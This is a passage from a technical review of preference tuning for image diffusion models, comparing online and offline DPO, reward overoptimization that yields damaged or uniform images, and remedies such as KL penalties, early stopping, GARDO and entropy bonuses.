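Language-model researchers have asked why online training should help when its reward model learns from the same human choices as offline DPO. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two approaches have the same optimum under ideal conditions, including that the reward model and the generator can represent the same set of rewards. In their summarization experiments, online DPO still beat offline DPO with the same optimizer, settings and human data. The online version sampled 25 answers per prompt and paired the answers that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Nearly tripling the fresh data by adding prompts barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that more samples simply make optimization easier. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is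 simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn more from limited data than a generator can. In support, they found that a much smaller reward model picked the best of several answers about as well as one the size of the generator. The same may hold for images, but many image experiments use a detector or a separately trained scorer, which also adds information that the preference pairs lack.

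Developers can combine offline and online training in production models. The 2025 technical report on Qwen-Image, a large image generator from Alibaba, describes relatively large-scale DPO followed by a smaller amount of GRPO for refinement. The main reason it gives is that DPO takes less compute to scale, whereas GRPO has to generate and score images throughout training. The order also makes sense because GRPO is more effective once the model succeeds at least occasionally on difficult prompts. But a production recipe isn't a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show that this order works better than the reverse.

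## When does stronger optimization become reward hacking, and is offline training exempt?

A reward measures only part of what people want from an image, and a model can raise its score by neglecting the rest. The two main problems are worse individual pictures and a loss of variety, where the pictures stay attractive but are almost all the same. Researchers call both reward hacking, although the causes differ.

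### What hacking looks like in images

Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train a diffusion model on an aesthetic score, with prompts that each named a common animal. The images improved at first, but with more training the model produced very similar high-scoring pictures. In another test, they rewarded images that JPEG compresses badly. With too much training, the model filled its pictures with strong fine texture, the content became harder to recognize, and an octopus gained extra arms.

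Training on a reward that measures a single property tends to damage individual images. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write given words in its images. When prompted for a storefront with a word on it, the tuned model wrote the word, but the image was noisy, with a blurred background and visible artefacts. The reward depends only on how closely the text matches the prompt, so a ruined background doesn't lower it as long as the letters stay legible.

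*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes a similar split. In the experiments, rewards fitted to human preferences led to recurring styles and colours. Rule-based rewards usually did more harm, such as missing or simplified backgrounds, which could appear very early in training.

Tuning on a preference reward can also make a model follow its prompts less closely. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) tuned two generators with DRaFT on PickScore and HPSv2. The images became more cartoonish, even when the prompt asked for a photo. They also matched their prompts less well than the untuned models' images did, as measured by CLIP.

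### Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained the same model on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty. They then scored its images on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts unrelated to the training tasks. DeQA is a multimodal language model that rates distortions and damaged textures.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Trained score, before and after | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
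|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

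The two GenEval runs reached the same trained score, but the one without the penalty badly damaged the model's images, so comparing rewards alone would not reveal the damage. With the penalty, DeQA stayed close to its original value and ImageReward rose.

In the PickScore run without the penalty, all three quality scores in the table went up, but the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. These metrics rate each image separately, so they can't detect the loss of variety. Liu and colleagues show the collapse in example images but don't measure it. They suggest that the quality scores didn't fall because PickScore overlaps with the metrics used for evaluation. That overlap also makes the scores weak evidence of real improvement.

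With the penalty, the aesthetic score still fell slightly in the GenEval and text runs, and Liu and colleagues report occasional hacking on certain prompts. Training also took longer.

### Does the penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

Liu and colleagues conclude from these runs that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because with a suitable penalty the model eventually reaches the same high reward and keeps its image quality. Liang and colleagues instead find that the penalty mainly slows training, and that runs with and without it show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards. They give no scores, images or penalty strength for the KL runs.

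The two set-ups differ in several ways that could affect the answer. The table compares their GenEval experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| | Liu and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval score before training | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| GenEval score after training | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Reward for a partly correct image | Partial credit | Zero |
| Denoising steps in training | 10 | 40 |
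| Training length | Longer with the KL penalty | 300 iterations, or 1,200 updates |
| Evidence on hacking under KL | Automatic scores and example images | A description of the images |

The starting scores probably differ so much because Liang and colleagues turn off classifier-free guidance. Their model starts much lower, so it has to change more. If every prompt had the same success rate, raising it from 0.20 to 0.95 would require at least 1.34 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.29 nats from 0.63. Without guidance, the untuned model also makes poor pictures, with an HPSv2.1 score of 0.175, so a penalty that pulls toward it does less to protect image quality.

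A KL penalty and early stopping can give different results when the network learns some changes faster than others. Suppose the reference model draws two independent numbers, a and b, each from N(0, 1). The reward is a + b, but only a improves the picture, while b exploits an error in the scorer. With a KL penalty, training shifts both means to 1/β, so half of the reward gain comes from better pictures. At an average reward of 2.2, both means are 1.1. If training has no penalty and shifts b ten times as fast as a, stopping at the same reward gives means of 0.2 for a and 2.0 for b, so only 9% of the gain comes from better pictures.

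In this example, the penalty does better than early stopping because the hack is quick to learn but requires as much KL divergence as a real improvement. If the network learned the hack and the improvement equally fast, the two methods would give the same model, as Liang and colleagues' account implies. The penalty doesn't remove the hack in either case, because the objective counts false gains the same as real ones. The two papers could therefore both be right about their own experiments.

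He et al. provide further evidence, although four of them also worked on Flow-GRPO. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, an online method. HPSv3 is a newer preference score that the model did not train on. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Run | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
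| Untuned model | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 4.87 | 1.14 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 13.70 |

Between steps 400 and 1,200, the penalized run gained reward and lost quality on all three other scores, which fits the view that the penalty delays hacking. But its HPSv3 score at a GenEval score of 0.90 was still far above the unpenalized run's at 0.94. The four-point difference in GenEval may explain some of that gap. Most of the penalized model's loss of diversity had happened by step 400, when it had gained only nine points on GenEval.

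Passaro and colleagues' comparison of drift at equal reward also suggests that the effect is real, because a stronger pull toward the pretrained model preserved more variety at the same GenEval score. But they measured drift and variety, and a model can keep its variety while every picture gets worse.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to train the same model on the same reward with several penalty strengths, including zero, and a fixed guidance setting. They could then compare the first saved model from each run to reach a given score. Using the first one matters because Liu and colleagues' unpenalized run learned faster, so it may have kept training after first reaching 0.95, and some of its damage may have occurred then. Researchers would also need to measure diversity and have people judge the images without knowing which run made them. If quality depended only on the reward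 reached, the penalty would only slow training.

### Does collapse follow from maximizing reward?

Clark and colleagues see the collapse onto one picture as a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards. Jena and colleagues argue that a better reward wouldn't help, because maximizing the expected value of any reward leads to collapse. Their proof formalizes the first section's point that the average score can't exceed the best image's score, and equals it only if the model never makes a lower-scoring image.

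The argument explains why dropout, one of the remedies Clark and colleagues tried, failed. They randomly switched off parts of the reward network, but the model still collapsed even when they switched off 95%. Jena and colleagues point out that averaging over the random choices gives a new reward function, which has its own highest-scoring image.

The proof is correct, but it describes the end point of unlimited training with no restraint, and a real run may stop long before that. The proof also depends on only one or a few images having the highest reward. If a rule gives every correct image a score of 1, any mixture of correct images is optimal, including one as varied as the reference model's correct images.

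Yet variety also falls with rule-based rewards. When He et al. trained on GenEval with GRPO and no KL penalty, diversity fell from 21.84 to 15.60. The proof doesn't explain this loss, so the training process is probably the cause. If simple compositions pass the check more often than complex ones, training favours them until the model gets both right. Chance may also contribute, because nothing in the reward restores a style that has become rare.

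The proof also doesn't explain why individual pictures deteriorate. A perfect reward would give a low score to a correct word on a ruined background, so that failure comes from a flawed reward. Variety can be lost even when every score is accurate, because a reward that scores images one at a time doesn't measure variety. Clark and colleagues' explanation therefore fits the damaged pictures better, while Jena and colleagues' better fits the collapse onto one image.

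The proof by Jena and colleagues applies only to methods that maximize expected reward and nothing else, although they say it makes no assumption about the tuning algorithm and name DPO as an example. DPO's theoretical target, the tilted distribution, keeps some probability on every image the reference model can make. DPO's collapse on single labels has a different cause.

The best way to restrain optimization seems to depend on the model and the reward. Jena and colleagues trained with eight strengths of KL penalty, and each run took 32 GPU hours. A strength of 10 gave good images on SDXL, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. They also compared the penalty with scaling down the learned weights, which Clark and colleagues had found more effective. Scaling tended to balance reward and variety better after training on PickScore, but the KL penalty seemed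 better after training on HPSv2, so neither method is reliably better.

The paper's own method, annealed importance guidance, leaves training unchanged and combines two models during sampling. It relies mostly on the untuned model in the early denoising steps, which determine the composition, and shifts to the tuned model toward the end. Participants in a 36-person study rated the resulting images as more varied and better than plain DRaFT's, so much of the lost variety was recoverable without retraining. The method works less well when the reward concerns the number or position of objects, because the untuned model may already have got these wrong in the early steps.

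### Penalizing only the suspicious images

A KL penalty on every image also limits useful changes. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The untuned model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO reached 9% with a penalty weight (β) of 0.04, 27% with 0.01, and 28% with no penalty.

Their method, GARDO, applies the penalty only where the reward looks untrustworthy. It measures each image's uncertainty by calculating the share of the batch that the image beats on the trained reward, then subtracting the average share it beats on two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 40% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.65. The penalty initially applies to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty, and GARDO adjusts this share during training.

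GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one at least every 100 updates, so that an outdated reference doesn't hold training back. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours good images that differ from the others.

The table compares GARDO with GRPO. The GRPO runs with a KL penalty use a β of 0.01 and don't divide the advantages by their standard deviation.

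| Task and method | Steps | Trained score | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| Text, GRPO without KL | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| Text, GRPO with KL | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, GRPO without KL | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
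| GenEval, GRPO with KL | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO nearly matched unpenalized GRPO's scores on the trained metrics and avoided most of the damage. It also drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, more often than any GRPO run. On GenEval, though, its HPSv3 score was slightly below the untuned model's.

The diversity result needs some caution because the feature network DINOv3 supplies both the distances used in training and the diversity score. Without the diversity term, the GenEval run had a diversity score of 19.98 and an HPSv3 score of 8.61. With it, the HPSv3 score rose to 9.27, which is better evidence that the term helped because HPSv3 was not used in training.

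The experiment also doesn't establish that GARDO works because it penalizes only suspicious images. GARDO uses a β of 0.04 on about a tenth of the images, which averages 0.004 across the batch, while the GRPO runs in the table use 0 or 0.01 on every image. A run with 0.004 on every image would show whether GARDO succeeds by choosing the right images or partly by using a weaker penalty. GARDO also sets no limit on total drift, because the reference model keeps moving. Extending the text run to 1,400 steps raised text accuracy to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 to 9.51 and diversity to 21.03.

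Training on several rewards at once is another defence. When Liang and colleagues added a human-preference score to GenEval, the model still drew the right objects and put fuller scenes around them. The extra reward delayed hacking and made it milder, but the model could still come to rely on shortcuts in a long run, so they still recommend early stopping. In experiments by He and colleagues, mixing ImageReward and an aesthetic score into the text reward made text accuracy improve much more slowly.

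### How offline training can go wrong

Diffusion-DPO doesn't query a reward model during training, so the model can't discover new images that a scorer overrates, but it can still learn the flaws in its preference labels. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the more saturated of two otherwise equal images. Under the Bradley–Terry model, saturation then has a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If half of the reference model's images are saturated, the tilted distribution has 60% saturated images with β = 1 and 98% with β = 0.1. A mild bias among annotators can therefore become a nearly universal style, even though all the images and labels were collected before training.

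Automatic labels can also carry a scorer's errors into a fixed dataset. GDRO trains on stored rewards, so the model never received a score for a new image during its run. It still showed something close to ordinary reward hacking on the text task when β was too low.

Offline training can also overfit its pairs. Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, report that Diffusion-DPO and two related methods are prone to overfitting and reward hacking in long runs. The two related methods train on the model's own images, so the problem isn't specific to either kind of data. Their remedy is a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads. With a bonus of strength γ, the ideal distribution becomes proportional to

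p_ref^(β/(β+γ)) · exp( r/(β+γ) )

The first exponent is less than 1, which flattens the reference distribution and makes rare images more common. Dividing the reward by β + γ instead of β also weakens its effect.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that language models trained with DPO and two similar methods gave worse answers once KL divergence grew large, much as they do with reinforcement learning. The decline often began before the end of the first pass through the dataset.

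### Fixed data or a small dose?

Diffusion-DPO rarely shows such damage at its usual settings, but those settings let each weight move only about a four-hundredth as far as DDPO's do, as calculated in the third section. Kang and colleagues' model collapsed when they raised the learning rate fivefold, and its images also broke down when they kept replacing the reference model without a limit. Both failures happened on a fixed dataset, so the model had been safe before because its settings allowed little change, not because the data was fixed.

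Fixed data does provide some protection, because a scorer's mistakes matter only if they affect images in the dataset. If the original model ruins the background but writes the text correctly in one image per million, GDRO's text dataset of about 314,000 images has a 73% chance of containing no such image, in which case the labels can't reward it. An online model can move toward such images gradually. For example, once slightly blurred images score a little higher, the model makes more of them, some are blurrier still, and those score higher too.

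This protection is strongest for plain imitation, which keeps the model close to its examples. It is weaker for Diffusion-DPO, whose negative weights can push the model toward images that nobody has labelled, and a fixed dataset can't correct the model when that happens. An online scorer at least gives low scores to new images that fail its test, so an online model that hacks its reward usually still scores well. When Kang and colleagues' offline model collapsed, even its PickScore fell below the untuned model's, although PickScore and the offline model were trained on the same kind of human choices.

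Optimizing less limits both kinds of failure, online as well as offline. Early stopping, a low learning rate and scaled-down weights all do this, but they also reduce the gain. The evidence that Diffusion-DPO is safer than online training comes mostly from runs in which it also changed the model much less, so that evidence can't show how safe Diffusion-DPO would be if it were trained to the same reward.
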